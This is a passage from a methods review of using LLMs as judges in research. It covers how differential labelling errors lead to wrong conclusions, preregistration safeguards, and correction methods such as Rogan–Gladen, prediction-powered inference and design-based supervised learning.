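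The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses that compare two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each regression with the reference labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only one of the two regressions showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

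| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

False positives are a share of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the reference labels, and the next two columns are shares of the hypotheses with a significant difference. The overall risk weights both groups equally. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect size was off by 41% on average.

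The comparison with random labels suggests that differential error is common. Random labels rarely create a difference between groups, so they produced false positives only 8% of the time. GPT-4o's rate of 26% means its errors often differed between the two groups of texts, although some of its false positives were probably real differences that narrowly missed significance with the reference labels.

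Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. Together, their predictors explained only 15% of the variation, so it is hard to know in advance which results will be wrong. Of that 15%, 57% came from whether the reference labels showed a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold and 8% from the accuracy of the labels. The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on ideology and framing. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

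Close agreement among human raters did not guarantee a reliable result, nor did a pass on the Alternative Annotator Test. A judge that is as good as another human rater can therefore be unsuitable for a particular comparison.

Adding examples to the prompt or making it more detailed accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. No style of prompt was reliably safer, but changing the prompt could still change the result for a particular hypothesis, and a researcher could exploit this. In 94.4% of cases where the reference labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a true one in 68.1%.

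Much of this follows from the number of attempts. With 18 models and five prompts for each, a researcher can test a hypothesis 90 ways, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The figures measure how much freedom a dishonest researcher has rather than how often honest researchers reach wrong conclusions.

The 31% for GPT-4o is also only a rough guide to the risk in a chatbot experiment today. The risk may be lower because newer models label more accurately. A shift in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 also counts as a wrong conclusion, even though little has changed. In addition, the groups often differed in topic or vocabulary, whereas random assignment makes the participants in each condition similar. But the treatment still changes the chatbot's replies, which the judge reads. The team also removed texts on which human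 raters disagreed, so real data may be harder to label.

### A judge that counted reports of errors as errors

Differential error can come from the rubric instead of the model. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined his own study, in which teams of three AI agents planned a trip. He deliberately named the wrong destination in the booking agent's instructions. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent received everything its teammates wrote. GPT-4o mini compared each output with six true facts and flagged every fact that the output contradicted.

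The average share of flagged facts rose from 29% without messages to 55% with them. Rodrigues had interpreted an earlier version of this result as false information spreading from one agent to the others. But an agent that reads its teammates' messages can also report their mistakes. If a planner wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon although the trip is to Barcelona, the judge would flag the sentence because it mentions Lisbon.

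Rodrigues then had three judges from different companies label whether each output stated a wrong value as its own or attributed it to another source.

| What counts as an error | Change when agents share messages | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any contradiction (original judge) | +26.5 points | 22.5 to 30.5 |
| Any wrong value (new judges) | +20.0 points | 15.2 to 24.7 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | +22.0 points | 15.3 to 28.8 |
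| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | −2.1 points | −4.6 to 0.4 |

Of the 50 outputs from agents that had read the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none stated it as their own. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that false information had spread.

The new result is less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from only 10 trials with shared messages and people haven't yet checked the labels. In later trials with Claude models as judges, sharing messages lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree, but raised it by 1.6 points if one judge was enough. Sharing messages could still have a small effect in either direction, but not one close to 26 points.

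The rubric needed a separate category for reported errors. A stronger judge would not have prevented the mistake, because the three new judges reproduced most of the increase when any mention of a wrong value counted. The same could happen in a study of whether a warm chatbot spreads false health claims. If people tell the warm version more of their false beliefs, it will repeat more of them to correct them, and a judge that flags every false statement will make the warm version look less accurate.

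Rodrigues couldn't rescore the runs behind his first preprint because he had saved only the judge's summaries. Researchers should therefore save every text that a judge rates.

### Models that err in opposite directions

Social-desirability bias is the tendency to give an answer that seems acceptable instead of the most accurate one. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) looked for it in three small open models that labelled tweets. All three are far weaker than current judges, so the direction of their errors is more informative than their magnitude.

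Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Mistral missed 5% of hateful tweets but wrongly flagged 60% of the rest, and Qwen2.5 made similar errors. These errors raised the estimated share of hateful tweets from the true 43% to 75% with Mistral's labels and 71% with Qwen2.5's.

Kotte attributes both patterns to the models' training in acceptable behaviour, which might lead one model to avoid a harsh label and another to overuse it so as not to seem permissive. But this explanation would fit almost any lopsided error, and the models differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a team that changes judges could reach a different conclusion.

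Zephyr labelled 43% of the tweets as hate speech, which was the correct share, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. If 20% of the tweets in a second group were hateful, the same error rates would produce an estimate of 33%, and the true difference of 23 points between the groups would appear to be 10. A correct overall rate therefore doesn't show that a judge can accurately measure differences between groups.

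The prompt also affected the estimates. In a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it. Mistral's estimate was 37% with a prompt that stressed safety and fairness, and 54% with a prompt to reason first.

### Planning for errors before the data are in

Preregistration (publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis in advance) makes it harder to choose a judge because it gives the desired results. The plan should fix every choice about the judge, including how to treat refusals. Baumann and colleagues also recommend reporting the results of every preregistered combination of model and prompt, so that a finding can't depend on one convenient choice.

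*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that ordinary preregistration protects less when the texts and the model already exist, because a researcher can privately try many prompts and then register the best one. The paper proposes committing to a model that hasn't been released yet. This makes sense for existing collections of texts, although researchers can't test the model before committing to it. In an experiment with new participants, the conversations don't exist at registration, so ordinary preregistration still works if researchers develop the prompt on separate pilot data.

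Researchers can also specify in a plan which conclusion they will draw from each possible result. Rodrigues did this before his three new judges rated anything. He expected asserted errors to still rise by 7 to 8 points. They didn't, so he was committed under the plan to a different conclusion. But the plan was in a private repository, so outsiders can't easily confirm its date.

Hiding the condition from the judge is another easy safeguard. The judge's prompt should contain no condition label, no hypothesis and none of the chatbot's hidden instructions. If the instructions in one condition list manipulative tactics, a judge that reads them may find those tactics more readily. But hiding the condition can't remove differences in the replies. Rodrigues's original judge received only the facts and one output at a time, and its errors still varied with the condition.

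Researchers therefore also need to measure the judge's errors separately in each condition. People rate a random sample of replies from both conditions, without knowing the condition or the judge's labels. The sample must include replies that the judge did not flag. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes an LLM that labelled job adverts as remote or not. The LLM passed a check of its precision, but it had missed better-paid remote jobs, and the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. Only a check of both the adverts labelled remote and those labelled not remote corrected the estimate.

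The sample also needs to be fairly large. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.9 to 0.8 takes about 200 harmless replies per condition, which means about 250 replies per condition if a fifth are manipulative. With only 50 replies per condition, the estimated difference in specificity would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the study could detect only a very large difference.

Crayton also recommends checking the comparison directly by calculating the effect on the same sample with the judge's labels and again with the reference labels, and deciding in advance how large a gap between the two results is acceptable. In the example of the false 8-point effect, 250 replies per condition would be enough to estimate that error to within about 7 points. The team should also decide in the plan what it will do if the gap is too large, such as revise the rubric and rate everything again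 or use the human ratings to correct the estimate statistically.

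## Combining judge ratings with a smaller set of human ratings

Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if people rate a random sample of the same data. The judge rates every reply, and people rate a few hundred of them. Researchers then use the differences between the two sets of ratings on those few hundred replies to adjust the result for the whole study. Many teams already collect such human ratings but use them only to check agreement with the judge. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that these teams then discard the human ratings and analyse only the judge's.

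Correcting the judge's ratings with human ratings is meant to improve on two simpler options, both described in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). One is to treat the judge's ratings as correct, which gives a precise but possibly biased estimate. The other is to use only the human ratings, which gives an unbiased estimate that is imprecise when there are few ratings.

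### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It works backwards from the observed rate to the true one:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier manipulation example, the judge's specificity was 0.9 in the control condition but 0.8 in the treatment condition, so true rates of 20% and 30% appeared as 24% and 38%. With each condition's own error rates (sensitivity is 0.8 in both), the correction recovers the true rates:

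control: (0.24 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.7 = 20%

treatment: (0.38 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.6 = 30%

A team might instead pool its human ratings and use the average specificity of 0.85 for both conditions. The corrected rates are then 13.8% and 35.4%, and the estimated effect is about 21.5 points, further from the truth than the uncorrected 14. Pooling makes the denominator the same in both conditions, so the correction divides the observed difference by 0.65, which enlarges it even when it is already too large.

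*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warned in May 2026 about correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates. In its biology example, Gemma was slightly more accurate than Qwen, but the raw labels from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

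The paper suggests checking whether sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, differs between the things being compared. A clear difference is a good reason not to pool, but pooling can still be unsafe without one. On maths questions, the check found no clear difference, yet the pooled correction gave a gap of −8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3. In the manipulation example, J is 0.7 in one condition and 0.6 in the other. With 250 human ratings per condition, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.16, so the check would probably miss it. Researchers should therefore estimate error rates separately for each condition by default.

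Using separate error rates removes the bias but can leave a very imprecise estimate. In the biology example, the estimated difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to 53. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, and because the correction divides by J, such a small value magnifies sampling error.

When the behaviour is rare, the corrected rate also depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 flags 8.8% of replies, the rate in the DeepMind study under non-explicit steering, the corrected rate is 9.9% at a specificity of 0.99, 5.1% at 0.95, and an impossible −1.7% at 0.9. Estimating a specificity of about 0.97 to within 2 percentage points takes around 280 harmless replies.

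Lee and colleagues show that this correction stays valid even if the human-rated texts contain a different share of true cases from the full dataset, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A team could therefore add manipulative replies from a pilot study to estimate sensitivity more precisely. But those replies must be as hard to recognise as the ones in the experiment. Obvious examples would lead the team to overestimate the judge's sensitivity, which would make the corrected rate too low.

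### Correcting with the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't require error rates at all. For an average or a percentage, the estimate is

corrected mean = judge's mean over all items + mean of (human rating − judge's rating) in the subsample

If the judge flags 24% of all control replies, and in the subsample its rate is 4 percentage points higher than the human raters' rate, the corrected rate is 20%. The same formula works for scores on a scale, where sensitivity and specificity don't apply directly.

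The method corrects for an unlucky subsample. Suppose that people rate 250 control replies and that, by chance, 60 of them are manipulative instead of the expected 50, so the human ratings alone give an estimate of 24%. The judge flags 67 of the same 250 replies (26.8%) but only 24% of all control replies, which suggests that the subsample contains more manipulation than the rest. PPI lowers the human estimate by the difference between the judge's two rates, to 24% + (24% − 26.8%) = 21.2%, which is closer to the true 20%.

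An inaccurate judge adds more noise than information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the judge's contribution by a weight:

corrected mean = human mean in the subsample + weight × (judge's mean over all items − judge's mean in the subsample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The best weight depends on how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones, and researchers can estimate it from the subsample. It is about 0.6 in the example's control condition.

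The table applies each method to the manipulation example, in which the judge rates 6,000 replies per condition and people also rate 250 of them. The margins come from the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues, in *PPI++*, and in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). These formulas assume that replies are independent, so the real margins would be wider if several replies came from the same conversation.

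| Method | Average estimate of the 10-point effect | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge only, uncorrected | 14 points | ±1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled error rates | 21.5 points | ±3.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 10 points | ±10.4 |
| Human ratings only | 10 points | ±7.5 |
| PPI | 10 points | ±7.1 |
| PPI with the best weight | 10 points | ±6.1 |

The two biased methods have the smallest margins, which makes them look more trustworthy than they are. The Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates is less precise than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human ratings only to estimate the judge's errors and not as direct evidence of how many replies are manipulative. Weighted PPI is therefore the better choice for a random subsample.

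*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example with scores instead of labels. A student compares an ordinary chatbot prompt with one that asks for plain writing, on 60 items each. The judge gives longer outputs higher scores, and plain writing is shorter, so its scores show almost no difference between the prompts (−0.08 on a 25-point scale). The student then rates 15 random outputs per condition without knowing which condition they come from, and uses PPI to correct the comparison. PPI can correct for the judge's bias because it estimates that bias in each condition from the gap between the human and judge scores. This requires random sampling and good human ratings.

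Researchers need to correct the specific statistic that their study reports. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate AI on occupational tasks, tested several ways of adjusting the judge's scores. One of them, shifting the scores by a constant, brought the average rating to within 0.003 points of the human average, but the share of outputs scoring 7 or higher was still wrong by a median of 11 percentage points. A study that reports the share of "highly empathic" replies should therefore apply prediction-powered inference (PPI) to that yes-or-no label rather than the underlying score.

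### Sampling some replies more often than others

A simple random subsample can waste human effort when the behaviour is rare, because most of the replies that people read will be harmless. Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, allows the team to choose some replies more often, provided that it knows each reply's probability of selection and that no probability is zero. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method, which works as follows:

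1. Choose replies for human rating with known probabilities.
2. Use the human-rated replies to train a model that predicts the human rating from the judge's label and other information, such as the topic. Predict each reply's rating with a model trained on other replies.
3. For replies that people did not rate, keep the prediction. For those that they did, use prediction + (human rating − prediction) / probability of selection.
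4. Use the resulting values as the outcome in the study's ordinary analysis, such as a regression.

Suppose a reply is manipulative, people would rate it 1, and the predicted rating is 0.7. If the reply has a 5% chance of being selected for human rating, its value is 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.05 = 6.7 when people rate it and 0.7 when they don't. Over many possible samples, these values average 0.05 × 6.7 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 1, the correct rating, although neither makes sense as a rating on its own. With a worse prediction of 0.2, the two values would be 16.2 and 0.2, and the average would still be 1. Bad predictions make the result noisier but don't bias it.

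The DeepMind study shows why the probabilities matter. If the judge flags 528 of 6,000 replies, a team could have people read half of the flagged replies (264) and one in twenty of the others (274). Suppose they find manipulation in 200 of the flagged replies and 8 of the others. Each flagged reply they read represents two flagged replies, and each of the others they read represents about twenty, so the estimate is about 400 + 160 = 560 manipulative replies, or 9.3%. Averaging the human ratings without these weights would give 39%. If people read only flagged replies, as in the study's challenge set, the others have no chance of selection and DSL can't be used.

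*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) groups DSL, PPI and several other methods together because they all correct predictions with human labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* tested DSL on 18 classification tasks and found that it had little bias and that its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared DSL with PPI in samples of realistic size in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* and found a trade-off between bias and precision. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) summarises their results as showing that DSL is often more efficient, though this varies by setting. PPI is simpler for comparing two averages, while DSL suits unequal sampling and regressions with several variables.

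Whichever method a team uses, the human ratings for the correction must be separate from those it used to write the prompt. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend keeping the human-labelled subset apart from prompt examples and training data. If the team has adjusted the prompt until the judge does well on certain replies, the judge will make fewer errors on those than on the rest, and a correction based on them will be too small. Fang and colleagues also recommend balancing the subset across categories. This helps to measure accuracy, but a correction for the whole study then has to account for some categories being sampled at higher rates than others.

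### How much precision the judge adds

With the best weight and a very large number of judge-rated items, *n* human ratings give an estimate as precise as

effective number of human ratings = *n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better for yes-or-no ratings with simple random sampling, if it uses only these ratings and no other information about the items.

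| Correlation between judge and people | 200 human ratings are worth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 313 |
| 0.8 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

A correlation of 0.6 between judge and human ratings reduces the number of human ratings needed by only about a third. The relevant correlation is the one within each condition, because a judge that can only distinguish a sycophantic chatbot from a neutral one does not improve the estimate for either.

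The judge can make up for missing human ratings but not for missing participants, so the number of conversations limits how much it can improve precision. The study of conversations about feminism had 452 conversations. If people rated 100 of them and the judge's correlation with people were 0.8, the combined estimate would be about as precise as one from 199 human ratings. With the same 100 human ratings and unlimited conversations for the judge to rate, it would be about as precise as one from 278.

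Adding judge ratings can also fail to improve the estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the weighted method as essentially never worse than using human ratings alone, but this guarantee applies to large samples, where researchers can estimate the weight accurately. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, adding the judges' scores made confidence intervals for the average rating 1% to 10% wider than those from human ratings alone, even with a tuned weight. The judges predicted human ratings no better than a simple program that used only the words in the response.

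### Deciding how many human ratings to collect

Kim turns these formulas into a way to plan a study. The researcher first calculates how many ratings the study would need if people rated everything. If that number is *n*\*, the judge rates *N* items, and *R*² is the squared correlation between judge and human ratings, then

human ratings needed = *n*\* × (1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n*\* / *N*)

Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and *R*² is 0.7 (a correlation of about 0.84). If the judge rates 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65. If it rates 400, they need to rate 93. Even with unlimited judge ratings, people would still need to rate 200 × 0.3 = 60 items, so having the judge rate far more than 2,000 would reduce the human work only slightly.

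To compare conditions, researchers can apply the formula to each one. Detecting the rise in manipulation from 20% to 30% takes about 290 human ratings per condition if they are used alone. With the judge from the example and 6,000 replies per condition, about 170 would be enough in the control condition and 200 in the treatment condition. The treatment condition requires more because the judge is less accurate there.

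The main risk is overestimating *R*². Researchers must estimate it from a pilot study, and a pilot with unusually varied texts, like the fact-checked messages in the political persuasion study, will overstate it. If a team planned for an *R*² of 0.7 and the true value were 0.4, its 65 human ratings would be equivalent to about 106, not the planned 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values.

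Kim also shows how to divide the human ratings between types of items. Suppose there are 500 items where *R*² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings then takes at least 94, with 33 for the first type and 61 for the second. Kim compares this with a design that requires 195, but that design puts most of its human ratings where the judge is already good. Rating the same share of both types would take about 101, only 7 more than the best allocation. The largest saving Kim reports over equal shares is 12.9%.

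Kim was motivated by the empathy study, in which the judge agreed with experts far more on some components than on others. However, shifting human ratings from one component to another helps only if the study reports an average across components. A study that reports "validates emotions" and "dismisses emotions" separately needs enough human ratings for each. The formula also assumes one human rating per item, and Kim notes that conversations with several turns need further work.

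### Corrections tested on published studies

Baumann and colleagues tested whether human labels would have prevented the wrong conclusions in their 37 labelling tasks. They compared 21 techniques, which differed in how they chose texts for human labelling, how they chose the model, and how they used the labels. The three main ways to use the labels were to analyse only the human labels, to combine human and LLM labels without a correction, and to combine them with a correction. The corrections were DSL and confidence-driven inference (CDI), which selects more texts for human labelling where the LLM is predicted to be wrong and also adjusts the weight given to the LLM labels.

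Replacing some LLM labels with human ones and leaving the rest uncorrected gave false positives in 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed no difference. With 100 human labels alone, the rate was around 10%. CDI reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially.

However, the corrected methods missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected combination did. Baumann and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable statistical trade-off. A corrected estimate based on 100 human labels has a wide confidence interval, so it will often fail to detect a real difference. The uncorrected combination finds more real differences partly because it does not correct for the LLM's bias and reports differences more readily, including false ones.

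With 1,000 human labels and no LLM labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the LLM. LLM labels reduced the risk only when very few human labels were available. Using the human labels to pick the best of 18 models lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. How the researchers chose texts for human labelling made little difference.

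These results seem to conflict with the theory that a well-weighted correction is at least as precise as human labels alone. Small samples could explain much of this, because an unstable estimate of the weight or of the prediction model can reduce precision by more than the LLM ratings increase it. The strongest model in the comparison was GPT-4o, and the ranking of methods could change with current models, since corrections are more worthwhile when the judge's ratings correlate more closely with human ratings. The danger of combining ratings without a correction is less likely to disappear, because it comes from errors that differ between groups.

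### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The scores must be yes-or-no, such as whether a model's answer is correct, and the judge must agree with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct. *ρ*² then can't exceed 0.5, so an estimate from 200 human labels and the judge's ratings is at most as precise as one from 400 human labels alone, however many answers the judge rates.

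Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings is 0.44, so adding the judge's ratings makes each human label only as informative as about 1.8 human labels used alone.

The theorem is meant for judges that evaluate models more capable than themselves, but it depends only on how common each label is and how often the judge is right, so it also applies to rare behaviour in a chatbot study. If 95% of replies are harmless, a judge that is right at most 95% of the time can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even if it is a far better model than the chatbot. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 would be right 94% of the time, and 200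 human labels combined with its ratings would be about as informative as 300 human labels alone.

More accurate judges can save more human ratings. If a judge makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates, the saving is limited to a factor of four, and if it makes a fifth as many, to a factor of ten. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For instance, recognising a false promise may be easier than persuading someone without making one. Dorner and colleagues also mention more sophisticated sampling as a possible way around the limit, although it rarely helped much in their experiments.

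They tested real judges on multiple-choice questions and on chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The best possible gain stayed below a factor of two in almost all cases, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two on the multiple-choice questions. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

### Human ratings that miss the construct

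These methods all treat the human ratings as correct. If the human ratings are wrong, the correction moves the judge's ratings towards the wrong answer. Suppose a judge gives a chatbot's replies an average empathy score of 3.0, which is accurate, while crowdworkers rate the same replies at 3.6 because they mistake politeness for empathy. PPI would move the estimate from 3.0 to 3.6. If crowdworkers overrate only the warmer of two chatbots, the correction creates a difference between the chatbots that the judge's ratings didn't show.

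If human raters have the same error rates in both conditions, their errors shrink the estimated effect, just as a judge's do. Suppose people catch 80% of manipulative replies and wrongly flag 5% of the others. A true effect of 10 percentage points would then be estimated as 7.5, even if the judge's ratings were perfectly corrected to match the human ratings.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* proposes a second layer of correction. The judge rates everything, ordinary raters label a random subsample, and a more careful process determines the correct label for a random part of that subsample. As in ordinary DSL, the team must know the probability of selection at each stage. This method suits constructs where experts clearly do better than crowdworkers, such as the empathy ratings in which crowdworkers were too generous.

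Even with the extra layer, the result depends on the final set of labels, which may still contain a bias that experts and crowdworkers share. Kim's framework also assumes that human disagreement is only noise, so if a team's raters understand the construct differently, the team first has to decide whose judgement to estimate.
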